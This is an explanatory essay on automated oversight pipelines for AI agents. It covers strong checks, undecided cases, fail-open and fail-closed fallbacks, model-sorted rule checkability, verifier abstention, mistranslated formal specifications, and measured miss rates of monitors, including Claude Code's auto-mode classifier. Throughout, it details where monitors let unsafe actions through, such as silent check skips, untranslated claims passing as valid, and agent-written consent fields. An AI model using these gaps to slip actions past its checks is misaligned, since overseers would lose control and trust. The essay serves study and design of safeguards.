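# What AI oversight should do when its strongest check cannot decide

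## Strong checks and the cases they leave undecided

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces, or proposes to do, before anyone relies on it. More and more of these systems are agents, which are language models that run commands, edit code and answer customers, often thousands of times a day. No person can read all of that, so most checking is automatic, usually in a pipeline. The system proposes an output or an action, one or more checks examine it, and a controller, which is ordinary program code, uses the results to let it through, send it back, or stop.

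*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes a small pipeline of this kind. A gate, which is fixed program logic such as a format test or a compiler, first checks every proposed step. Steps that pass may then go to a judge, a language model that answers one question. The controller enforces both verdicts, and every run ends either with an answer that the checks accepted or with an abstention labeled with the level at which the work failed.

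Pipelines have two main uses. At run time they gate actions, so that a payment goes out or a command runs only if it clears the checks. In training they supply rewards. A program checks each attempt at a task, and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that pass. Both uses require a decision even when the checks reach no verdict. The system has to run the command or block it, and the training process has to give the attempt a reward or drop it from the data. A wrong acceptance at run time lets one bad action through, while in training it reinforces the bad behavior.

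The strong check is the most reliable check in a pipeline. It may be an exact rule, a test suite, or a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Its acceptances are almost never wrong, but it leaves some cases undecided, neither accepting nor rejecting them. Its coverage is the share of cases it accepts or rejects, and the fallback is whatever the pipeline does with the rest.

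The oversight pipeline protects a safety property, which is a stated limit on what it may let through, such as no unsafe actions or at most 1 in 1,000. A check is sound if it never accepts a case that violates the property. (*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a stricter sense, in which the rejections must also be right.) A check is complete if it accepts every case that satisfies the property and rejects every case that does not. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a check that never accepts anything is sound. It is harder to make a sound check that accepts cases often enough to be useful.

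### Why a sound check cannot decide everything

No strong check on programs can decide every case, however well it is engineered. Suppose the check must establish that a program never performs some forbidden operation. If the program performs the operation at step 5,000, running it that far confirms the violation, but no comparable test confirms safety, because a program that has run for a million steps without performing the operation may still perform it on the next.

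Pérez-Acle shows that no kind of evidence would let a check confirm every safe program. Given any computation, one can write a program that runs the computation and then performs the forbidden operation. That program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A check that could confirm every safe program could therefore also confirm that a computation runs forever whenever it does, which the classical result on the halting problem rules out. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short, readable program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, a question still open in November 2026.

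A second construction uses the check itself. Let a program run a copy of the check on its own code and perform the forbidden operation if and only if the copy accepts. A sound check cannot accept this program, because the program would then perform the operation. The program is therefore safe, but the check never confirms that it is.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem of 1953 to distinguish checks on a program's behaviour from checks on its structure. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, but a structural property, such as having at most 100 states, is decidable. A designer can therefore get a verdict on every case by replacing the behavioural rule with a textual one ("the forbidden operation appears nowhere in the code"), but the textual rule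 will reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle counted these rejections in tiny finite models, where exact answers are available. The textual rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

A check that leaves some cases undecided may still decide most ordinary ones. On all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a toy language, Pérez-Acle's sound methods certified 98.2% for safety and were never wrong. For confidentiality, which requires that the output not depend on a secret, they certified 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known. The share of cases a check can decide depends at least as much on the property being checked as on the check itself.

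### Kinds of silence

Most undecided cases have more ordinary causes than the halting problem, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another.

The simplest reason a strong check leaves a case undecided is that it runs out of time. *VerifierBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models write the programs that check agents' work. On one software task, the verifier written by the model Kimi K3 judged nine of 15 test cases, all correctly, and timed out on the other six. Verifiers written by two other models decided all 15 correctly. A longer limit or a quicker check might have decided the remaining six, though the records do not show what caused the timeouts. But Pérez-Acle proves that a check which is always right about what programs do within a given time limit must, on some programs, take about as long as that limit, so any faster check must abstain or err on some of them.

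When a check cannot decide because evidence is missing, more computing time will not help. If large refunds need a manager's approval and the approval record is not in the file, a person or program has to fetch the record.

Then there are rules that no fixed procedure can settle, however complete the file. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, contrasts "logs are retained for twenty-four months", which takes a few lines of code, with "the disclosure is adequate", which no code settles. The two sorts often sit inside one rule. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Whether three days have passed is arithmetic on two timestamps; whether the conflict is material needs a judge, human or otherwise. (Language models asked which rules are checkable often disagree on regulatory text, as Rhodes found.)

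A strong check may also be unable to decide because the question is not in a form it can use. Proof checkers and logic solvers work on formal statements, and most rules and actions have to be translated into them. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified reasoning, defends combining a learned translator with a sound solver. It argues that the solver remains the gatekeeper, whereas a learned judge in its place would offer only probabilistic soundness. That is right about the formula the solver receives, but if the translation is wrong, a correct proof of that formula does not answer the original question. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which puts a proof-based gate in front of an agent's tool calls, therefore states its guarantees relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs. When translation fails, the remedy is to repair the translation or the specification.

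Finally, the check may be broken or down. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that this is easily mistaken for a fault in the agent's work. When a check cannot parse a file, the right response depends on whose file it is. If the agent was supposed to write the file, the work is bad, and the agent should be told so and try again. If the file is the check's own reference data, a retry is pointless and the run should stop. The bytes may be identical in both cases, so the designer can declare in advance whose file it is. The paper's gates therefore return PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY. They may return INCAPACITY only when the call is malformed or when one of the check's own files is missing or unreadable. Empty output from the agent does not qualify, because it is a finding about the work.

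Before this rule was adopted, 84 of 233 deliberately damaged test cases were recorded as "not judged" and left out of the error rate, which made the rate look better. The opposite error, recording an unjudged case as a rejection, also occurs. In *VerifierBench*, a verifier written by GPT-5.6-sol expected structured data but received a bare user-ID string, and it failed all nine correct cases before examining any of them. *VerifierBench* classes this as an input-processing failure, but it would appear in the log as nine rejections.

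### Seven results from one deployed check

Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for AI models, compare a chatbot's answer with a company's written policy on, for example, parental leave. When the checks cannot decide, they report which type of undecided case it is. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced their general release that August.

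The check has two steps. First, several language models each translate the conversation into premises (the facts of the user's situation) and claims (what the answer asserts). Then a solver, a program that works out what follows from formulas, tests the claims against the policy's rules. Suppose the policy grants leave to full-time staff with more than 12 months' service. For a full-time employee with 18 months, the claim "you are eligible" follows, so the result is "valid". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors.

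AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* and its interface reference, *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, list the same seven result types. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the system's developers An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the exact conditions for these types in the following order of precedence.

| Result | Condition | Verdict | AWS's main advice |
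|---|---|---|---|
| tooComplex | Input exceeds processing limits | Undecided | Split the input, or report that verification failed |
| translationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | Undecided | Ask the user what they meant |
| noTranslations | Text does not fit the policy's vocabulary | Undecided | Serve unchecked, or use another filter |
| impossible | Premises contradict the policy | Undecided | Ask the user; then review the policy |
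| invalid | Rules and premises entail that the claim is false | Reject | Rewrite; block if that keeps failing |
| valid | Rules and premises entail the claim | Accept | Serve |
| satisfiable | Rules and premises entail neither | Undecided | Add the missing conditions, or ask |

The order of the tests matters because contradictory premises entail every claim. A check that tested for "valid" before "impossible" would therefore accept any claim about a self-contradictory case.

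"Satisfiable" is the most instructive of the seven. An and colleagues illustrate it with a park's price list and a senior visitor who has $35.40 to spend in the low season. A chatbot answers that this is not enough. That is true at the ordinary senior rate, at which the visit costs $35.75, but false if the visitor uses the discounted credits the park also sells, which bring the cost to just under $35.34. The solver returns an example of each case.

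The confidence score in that example was 1.0, the maximum, because all the translations agreed, yet the check still could not reach a verdict. Low confidence is a different problem. In Bedrock, it means that the translations diverge, and it prevents a verdict only because the operator has set a threshold (by default, all three translations must agree). Lowering the threshold produces verdicts in some ambiguous cases, but more of them will be wrong. No threshold can turn "satisfiable" into "valid". A "satisfiable" result is not a rejection either, because that would require a proof that the claim is false. But if the safety property is that the chatbot may say only what follows from the policy and the stated facts, a "satisfiable" claim provably violates it and should be rejected. The designer therefore has to specify the safety property, because whether a case is undecided depends on it.

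An and colleagues ran such a check three times on 563 question-and-answer pairs, using policies that no person had vetted. Across the three runs, it accepted 169 of 1,131 correct answers (14.9%) and 10 of 558 faulty ones. They report this as 99.4% "soundness", meaning that only 10 of all 1,689 decisions were wrong acceptances. As they acknowledge, this measure counts undecided cases as successes. Of the 179 acceptances, about 1 in 18 was wrong. If the solver is sound, these errors probably came from translating the answers or the policy itself. A small test supports this explanation. After people had vetted one airline's refund policy, the check accepted 20 of 44 correct answers and none of 18 faulty ones.

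An and colleagues' figures on repair are the best evidence that the response should depend on the kind of undecided result. They had a language model rewrite each failed answer using the check's feedback, for up to five rounds. This brought 68.8% of the "satisfiable" answers to "valid", compared with 24.6% of the ambiguous ones and none of the "impossible" ones. The same check scored the rewrites, so "valid" means that the check accepted an answer, not necessarily that the answer was true. For ambiguous and untranslatable answers, they found it more effective to revise the policy model than the answer.

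### Failing closed and failing open

Every pipeline has a fallback for cases its check can't decide, even if nobody planned it. A pipeline fails closed if it blocks these cases and fails open if it lets them through. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, fails closed because it admits only programs it can prove safe.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026), on checking agents' commands before they run, defends failing open with the case of a valid command that a naive check would reject but an abstaining check would let run. More often, failing open is just a convention for handling missing data. In the experiments in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a language model checks other models' decisions, and the software treats any verdict it cannot parse as no flag. A time limit can also make a check fail open. Pérez-Acle's bounded tests permit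 any program that has not misbehaved by the deadline. On random programs of 24 instructions, an eight-step test passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A 128-step test passed none of them, but the Goldbach program passed at every limit up to a million steps.

Bedrock's checks report results but never block answers, so customers decide what to do with them. Some defaults still tend to let unchecked answers through. On two of the three interfaces, a request without the right tags skips the check and succeeds with no error, and the only sign is a usage count of zero. AWS's advice for "noTranslations" includes serving the answer unchecked, and its sample code for picking the worst of several results ranks "noTranslations" as milder than "valid", so an answer that is half proved and half untranslated is labeled "valid". Yet AWS also tells developers to treat untranslated content as a warning sign. Its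 example is the claim that a student may hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note", which may pass as valid if the policy has no variable for fakery.

### An invented example: 10,000 actions

The following invented numbers illustrate how a fallback affects a safety property. An agent proposes 10,000 actions, and the strong check decides 8,000 of them, so its coverage is 80%.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
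|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the strong check | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Undecided | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| All actions | 9,820 | 180 | 10,000 |

Assume that the check is right whenever it decides, so it rejects the 80 unsafe actions and accepts the 7,920 safe ones. Unsafe actions make up 1% of the decided cases and 5% of the undecided. The example assumes a higher rate among the undecided cases because actions that are long, unusual or badly described are harder to check and may well be riskier too. If the pipeline fails open, all 100 unsafe actions in the undecided group go through. If it fails closed, it blocks them along with 1,900 safe actions.

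## Recognising that a check cannot decide

A fallback only protects against cases that the pipeline detects as undecided. In the example of 10,000 invented actions, suppose the pipeline fails closed but misclassifies 500 of the 2,000 undecided actions as decided and runs them. If 5% of those 500 are unsafe, the same rate as among all undecided actions, the pipeline has 25 accepted errors, even though its designer believes it blocks every action the check cannot decide.

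### Which rules can code settle?

Before any check runs, someone has to decide whether code can settle a given rule. A firm that writes its own rules can sort them by hand. Rhodes studies agents that work under other people's rules, such as financial regulation, which are so numerous that a language model does the sorting. The model sorts individual predicates, the separate conditions that a rule imposes. A predicate is checkable ("decidable", in Rhodes's terms) if a fixed procedure can settle it without interpretation.

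A model over-claims when it classifies a predicate that needs judgment as checkable by code, and under-claims when it sends a judge a predicate that code could check. Under-claiming wastes money on the judge, which shows up on the bill. Over-claiming is much harder to notice, because the code still returns a pass or a fail and the case never reaches the fallback. For example, if code decides whether a conflict is "material" under the conflict-of-interest rule, it may clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict.

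Rhodes had four models label 832 predicates from six sources. Repeating the task with reworded predicates and altered instructions brought the total to about 22,000 labels. Two sources were easy by design: instructions that a program can verify, and open-ended questions about quality. The harder ones were the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which regulates US brokers), and the rules of a deployed credit agent. The sixth source was a synthetic set with known answers.

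Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two models as (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of predicates on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. For every pair of models, kappa was 0.92 to 0.99 on the easy sets but 0.20 to 0.50 on the 231 predicates from regulation, where the models erred in different directions.

| Model | Over-claims, regulation | Under-claims, regulation | Over-claims, agent rules |
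|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

GPT-4o over-claimed the most on the agent's rules, though a designer who had tested these models only on regulation would have picked it as the cautious one. Rhodes's explanation is that agent rules look mechanical. For example, one rule forbids the agent from setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. Checking this looks like a database lookup, but the agent writes the field itself, so the lookup shows only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented.

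The percentages for agent rules rest on 24 predicates that need judgment. For 20 of these, the rule-set prescribes both code and a judge, and Rhodes counts them as needing judgment. If they were counted as not needing it, only four would remain, of which GPT-4o over-claimed three and Opus one. The size of the problem on agent rules is therefore quite uncertain.

One safeguard is to treat a predicate as checkable only if all four models classify it as checkable. On regulation, this accepted 33 predicates, 32 of them correctly (97%), but it found only a fifth of the checkable ones. On the agent's rules, it accepted 41, 34 of them correctly (83%), compared with 67% if every predicate were treated as checkable. Requiring unanimity works only if at least one model rarely mislabels uncheckable predicates as checkable. On regulation that model was GPT-4o, which alone was slightly more precise than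 the four-model panel and found more of the checkable predicates. The panel's advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which model that will be.

### COVER, and why a reference judge did not work

Rhodes's remedy, COVER ("corroborate-then-verify"), uses the models' votes only to nominate predicates and then tests the code that would enforce them.

1. Several models label each predicate. COVER first tries those that all of them call checkable, and tries others only while its budget lasts.
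2. A model writes a check for the predicate. The check consists of named facts, or slots, to read from the record of the agent's action, and a rule that code applies to them.
3. COVER rejects the check if its rule merely repeats the value of one slot, because the model that fills the slot would then be answering the whole question.
4. Enough of the slots must come from fields that the surrounding software writes and the agent cannot. The consent rule fails here.
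5. Changing some slot must change the verdict in at least one record. A check that always gives the same answer fails.
6. COVER rewords the records mechanically. The verdict must stay the same on a large enough share of them.

Code enforces the predicates that pass, and a judge handles the rest. The judge also decides if the record lacks a field or the check crashes. Rhodes calls this failing closed, but COVER does not block these cases, so their safety depends on the judge.

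An earlier version had a simpler second stage, which admitted a check if its verdicts matched those of a reference judge, another language model, on a set of test cases. Requiring perfect agreement admitted 43 of 173 AI Act predicates, and 79% of those 43 were truly checkable. But for 16 of them, the judge had given the same verdict on every case, so a check that always returned that verdict could match it. Among the other 27, where the judge's verdicts varied, 67% were checkable. The rate for all predicates with varied verdicts was 62%, so the test barely selected for checkability.

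Agreement between the code and the judge on the test cases predicted their agreement on fresh ones, which rose from 30% in the lowest group to 77% in the highest, but the share of checkable predicates showed no steady rise. The test had selected predicates on which the judge was predictable, whether or not they were checkable. For example, if a judge treats every conflict of interest above $10,000 as material and every smaller one as immaterial, a line of code can reproduce those verdicts perfectly, but materiality is still a matter of judgment. If the judge shares a blind spot with the models that nominated the predicate, a check that copies the judge's verdicts will repeat the resulting errors.

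COVER was only slightly more precise than a unanimous vote. When Rhodes ran it on the 73 agent rules with 36 synthetic action records, it admitted 20 rules and got three wrong. That made it 85% correct, against 83% for unanimity, but it left code able to handle only about half as many rules. On the half of the rules held back when Rhodes chose the thresholds, COVER got one of the 10 rules it admitted wrong, and unanimity got two of 19 wrong. With samples this small, the difference could easily be luck.

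Rhodes also tried filling each slot five times and trusting the checks whose answers stayed the same, but this separated checkable predicates from the rest no better than chance. A model that is confidently wrong gives the same answer each time, so consistency doesn't show that a predicate is checkable. For example, one check asked a model whether the agent had given restructuring advice, and the model answered identically every time even though the question requires judgment.

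The study has wider limits. A language model supplied the "true" labels for the regulatory predicates. When Rhodes had a person sort 53 FINRA rules instead, agreement among the models was again low (kappa 0.34 to 0.48), but all of them tended to under-claim. The opposed errors that had made unanimity look so precise did not reappear, at least for whole rules. The models are also old (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024). A small reasoning model that Rhodes added later over-claimed on 92% of the agent predicates that need judgment, so reasoning alone does not fix the problem, but this result is little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

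### Is the disagreement just honest ambiguity?

Perhaps the models disagree because the predicates are borderline, and people would disagree too. Rhodes replies that uncertainty would have shown up as hedging, but the models gave confident, opposite answers. This argument is unconvincing because the instructions forbade hedging.

Rhodes's second reply is that some models contradicted themselves when the same predicate came in different words. Under mechanical rewording, Opus reversed 33% of its labels on contested predicates and 5% on clear ones; for GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 7%. But a small push is most likely to change an answer in borderline cases, so this fits the ambiguity reading as well. (Llama reversed more of its clear labels than its contested ones, which fits neither.)

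An experiment that changed the instructions gives better evidence. If the models disagreed only because the task was vague, clearer instructions should lead them to the right answers. Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, and the share of AI Act predicates without a unanimous label fell from 65% to 34%. Across all the regulatory text, 71 predicates became unanimous, but the agreed label was right for only 58% of them, compared with 89% where the models had agreed without these additions. Labelling all 71 checkable would have been right 75% of the time. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones, the newly agreed labels were right 76% of the time. Much of the consensus evidently depended on the choice of examples.

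Even this does not refute the objection, because the scores rely on a model's labels, and those labels have no special authority when a predicate is truly ambiguous. Rhodes concedes that some of the contested predicates have no true type, and ambiguity probably explains part of the disagreement. But that is no reason to let a single model sort the predicates, because no fixed check can settle a predicate on which reasonable people would disagree. The right label for such a predicate would have been "unclear", which the models were not allowed to give.

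### Does a third verdict help?

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested what happens when a verifier may answer that it cannot tell. Their verifier is a language model that reads an agent's planned actions before they run. They built pairs of plans that differ only in the last action, which is correct in the clean plan and wrong in the bad one, for example because it cancels another customer's order. The verifier saw the last one, two, three, five or eight actions. Its score is the share of bad plans it rejects minus the share of clean plans it rejects, so a verifier that rejects everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

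Llama-3.3-70B, used as a verifier that could only accept or reject, scored 0.60 on retail tasks when it reviewed two actions and 0.04 when it reviewed eight. At eight, it rejected 97% of the bad plans but also 94% of the clean ones. The main cause was that none of the actions had run yet, so the verifier could not see the results that the last action depended on. When Han and colleagues supplied the real results, the score at eight actions rose to 0.49. Many of the rejections were cases that the verifier could not decide and had no other way to label.

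They then added a third verdict, "defer", for cases that the available observations could not settle. The last three columns below count only the plans that the verifier decided.

| Actions reviewed | Clean plans deferred | Bad plans deferred | Clean plans rejected | Bad plans rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 74% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 6% | 20% | 10% | 73% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 32% | 33% | 19% | 80% | 0.61 |
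| 5 | 45% | 42% | 47% | 78% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 61% | 38% | 75% | 93% | 0.18 |

The verifier deferred far more often on long retail plans, and was still not much good at judging the rest. At eight actions, it decided 12 of the 31 clean plans and wrongly rejected nine of those 12. It also accepted nine bad plans. A pipeline that blocked every deferred plan would stop 61% of the clean ones. However, in 93 of the 95 deferrals at that length, the verifier cited a missing observation, which identifies what the pipeline needs to fetch. On a second set of tasks, involving an agent working across several apps, the verifier deferred less often, and its score at eight actions did not differ significantly from its score at two. These results come from one model, and the retail result rests on 31 clean plans.

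Other tests suggest that the benefit depends on the model and the task. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, reports that better-calibrated models raised fewer false alarms by abstaining. But changing the wording of the prompt moved one model's rate of "uncertain" from 2.0% to 8.7%, so a coverage figure applies only to the model and prompt it was measured with. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.5 mark answers to medical questions as true, false or unknown. Working from its own knowledge, it chose "unknown" for about 2% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 89.7%, against 88.9% when it had to choose true or false. Its abstentions went with lower confidence, but they were too few to improve its accuracy much.

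The opposite failure, a verdict where the model should have abstained, is common even in recent models. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, claims to check against evidence. They could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset marks as conflicting, they picked a side in 21% to 48% of cases. The prompt had described the "conflicting" label at length and given three examples of it; with a bare list of labels, the rates were 59% to 64%. (Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's labels.)

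Yet the models could often detect the conflict when Xu asked, in a fresh conversation, only whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of the models answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, and for fewer than 12% of those on which they had correctly picked one. This suggests using one question to check whether a case can be decided and another to get the verdict, and letting program code act on the answer to the first. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) uses a related rule that gives no weight to a verdict unsupported by the available evidence. Separating the two questions does not fully solve the problem, however. Xu's controller, which combined a conflict detector with a confidence threshold, did only modestly better than the threshold alone, and the difference might be zero.

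### Proofs of the wrong statement

A strong check can also give a firm and correct verdict on the wrong question. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The formal specification says that the output must be in increasing order, and a proof checker confirms that the program satisfies it. But a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also satisfies the specification, which doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. The log would record an acceptance, so no fallback would start.

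*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound if it allows only behaviours that the requirement's author intended, and complete if it allows all of them. The sorting formula is complete but not sound, because it allows every intended output and also the empty list. No program can test whether a formula allows exactly the intended behaviours, because only the requirement's author knows what they are.

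*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often specifications written by models match the requirements. Three models received the requirements for programming-contest problems, along with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs, without knowing which were which. They wrote a specification for each program, and a verifier checked the program against it. An incorrect program should fail when checked against a faithful specification, but only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received one that Wang and colleagues could classify as faithful.

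Most of the other specifications did not reduce safety, because the verifier could not read or prove them. The dangerous ones let an incorrect program pass.

| Model | Correct programs accepted (of 500) | Incorrect programs accepted (of 903) | Share of acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |

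The last column depends on the benchmark's unusually high share of incorrect programs. If only 1 program in 20 were incorrect, roughly 1% to 3% of acceptances would be wrong at the same acceptance rates. That is still far too many for a safety property of 1 in 1,000. Wang and colleagues also ran the models with their thinking mode off, which may have made them look worse than they are.

More than half of the harmful specifications described the fault in the code the model had read, rather than simply being too weak. Hiding the code is a remedy, but on the correct programs, models that saw only the requirement and the function's signature produced half as many specifications that the verifier could prove.

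People make such errors too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined a standard benchmark of maths problems stated in Lean and found errors in about 40% of the formal statements. Even experts can be unreliable when judging whether a formal statement matches the original problem. For *ReForm* (2025), two experts compared each Lean statement with its original problem, and a third settled disagreements. *Fyan* (2026) later used 300 of these pairs to compare two automated judges. Under the experts' labels, only the first judge was right on 45 items, and only the second was right on 22. After the labels were re-checked, these counts changed to 24 and 43, reversing the ranking.

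The usual way to look for mismatches is back-translation. In Amster and colleagues' version, one model describes the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. Hiding the requirement matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards finding sorting in the statement. Their method caught 94.5% of faulty specifications in the programming language Dafny and 88.4% of faulty Lean statements, although researchers had planted most of the faults. For the strongest judge tested, a single direct comparison of the requirement and the formal statement worked about as well.

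The errors that a check misses tend to be subtle. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports 31 remaining errors in its translated rules. Back-translation found 17 of the 18 errors that recorded a permission or duty only as a grouping. In the errors it missed, the translated rule dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. A dropped condition could be the main purpose of an access rule.

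Some round-trip tests can miss errors in the original translation. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translated 64 safety requirements for dialysis into formulas, turned the formulas back into English, and formalised that English again. All 64 new formulas were equivalent to the originals. But if the first formula is wrong, an accurate English description of it will lead back to the same wrong formula. Only comparing that description with the original requirement checks the first translation, and the test did this with a similarity score. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) revises its rules until their verdicts match a model judge's reading of the policy, or until someone finds that the judge was wrong. The paper says this measures consistency with the model's interpretation, so it has the same weakness that Rhodes found in the reference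 judge.

Every automated test of translation described here relies on a model's reading at some point. A proof-based pipeline therefore still depends on a weaker judgment, made before the proof begins. How much this matters depends on how often the pipeline translates. If a policy rarely changes, people can review its formal version once and rely on it for thousands of cases. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that models can help by flagging suspect statements, but raise so many false alarms that experts must make the final decision. Where a model also translates each new case, as in Amazon's policy checks, nobody can review every translation in time. If a designer does not know how often the model mistranslates, they have good reason to treat even its proved cases as undecided.

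## When a fallback keeps the safety property

A fallback preserves a safety property if, whenever the property holds for the cases the strong check decides, it also holds for everything the pipeline lets through. Like soundness, preservation does not guarantee usefulness.

### Why rejecting is safe and accepting is not

One safety property is that no unsafe action gets through. An action gets through only if the strong check or the fallback accepts it. If the strong check is sound, it never accepts an unsafe action, so an unsafe action can get through only if the fallback accepts it. A fallback that can only reject therefore keeps the whole pipeline sound.

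A fallback may also replace an action with a more limited one, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The proof still holds if the limited action itself satisfies the safety property. If the draft goes into a shared folder where outsiders can read it, the fallback has in effect accepted an unsafe action.

A fallback that can accept cases preserves soundness only if it is sound too, and then the designer could make it part of the strong check. Most fallbacks that accept cases will accept some of the unsafe ones. The share of unsafe cases a fallback accepts is its miss rate, and this becomes the pipeline's miss rate on undecided cases.

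*Look Before You Leap* shows the difference in an experiment on code edits. An agent specifies an edit by quoting the code to be replaced, and the software searches the file for an exact match. The experiment kept this matching rule the same and compared two fallbacks for when the software finds more than one match. When the software refused these ambiguous edits, it never changed the wrong place, but when it took the first match, about 2% of edits silently landed in the wrong place.

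The principle that rejecting is safe is old in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a program and stop it before it breaks a rule, and showed that ruling out further runs of the program never violates a rule that such a mechanism can enforce. But this holds only for rules that apply to each run separately, and confidentiality is not such a rule. Suppose a pipeline blocks a chatbot's reply whenever the customer's file contains a fraud flag. A customer who knows how the pipeline works can infer the flag from the block, even though the blocked reply discloses nothing.

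The guarantee can also depend on a setting. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) used automated provers to show that its gate for agents' actions fails closed on all inputs, but the theorem assumes the gate is configured to fail closed. A companion check confirmed that the gate can also be configured to fail open, so an operator who switches to that setting loses the guarantee.

A weaker judge can be added without breaking soundness as long as it can only reject actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if an action must pass both an exact check and a judge, the pair accepts no unsafe action that the exact check alone would have rejected. The proof assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy, so an attacker who gets an action past the judge still has to get it past the exact check. However, the pair may reject more safe actions than the exact check alone. The judge's veto can be valuable.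 In Afoud and Wu's pipeline, the judge rejected answers that had passed every gate, for example because the evidence concerned a different entity.

This theorem does not help with undecided cases, however. If an action must pass both checks, it stays blocked until the exact check passes it, even if the judge approves. To release it, the designer has to let the judge's approval replace the missing verdict, and then the theorem no longer applies. Averaging the checks' scores can have the same effect less visibly, because a high score from the judge may outweigh a failed check. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give to industrial plants, prevents this by giving no overall score to any proposed action that fails a hard check.

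A claim that a fallback preserves a safety property should also name the property. In a preliminary run on synthetic data, Rhodes let code that had matched the reference judge take over about a third of the judge's evaluations, and reported that the switch, by construction, caused no missed violations. At best, the switch preserved the judge's standard.

### Counting accepted errors

Every unsafe case is either decided or undecided, so the expected number of accepted errors is:

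**accepted errors = (unsafe decided cases × strong check's miss rate) + (unsafe undecided cases × fallback's miss rate)**

In the invented example of 10,000 actions, 80 of the decided actions and 100 of the undecided ones are unsafe. If the strong check misses 0.1% of the unsafe actions it decides, and the fallback is a model judge that misses 10% of those it reviews, then on average the strong check accepts 80 × 0.001 = 0.08 unsafe actions per batch of 10,000 and the judge accepts 100 × 0.1 = 10. The next table compares some possible improvements.

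| Change | Errors from strong check | Errors from fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 10 | 10.08 |
| Strong check misses a tenth as many | 0.008 | 10 | 10.008 |
| Strong check decides 1,000 more actions, 50 of them unsafe | 0.13 | 5 | 5.13 |
| Strong check decides 1,000 more actions, 20 of them unsafe | 0.10 | 8 | 8.10 |
| Fallback misses half as many | 0.08 | 5 | 5.08 |

Making the strong check more accurate would help little, because even a perfect one would remove less than 1% of the errors. Raising its coverage would help much more, but how much depends on which cases it newly decides. Moving an unsafe action from the judge to the strong check prevents about 0.1 errors, while moving a safe one prevents none. If the extra coverage comes mostly from easy, harmless actions, coverage will improve more than safety does.

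Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for a two-stage check in which the second stage can approve actions the first has blocked. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a language model classifier approves or blocks its riskier actions in place of the user. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reviews whatever the first flagged.

The fast stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With the review added, the pipeline missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. Of the actions the fast stage had stopped, the review released about 95% of the harmless ones and about 11% of the dangerous ones (10.4 of 93.4 percentage points). The figures for dangerous actions are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, adding the review raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

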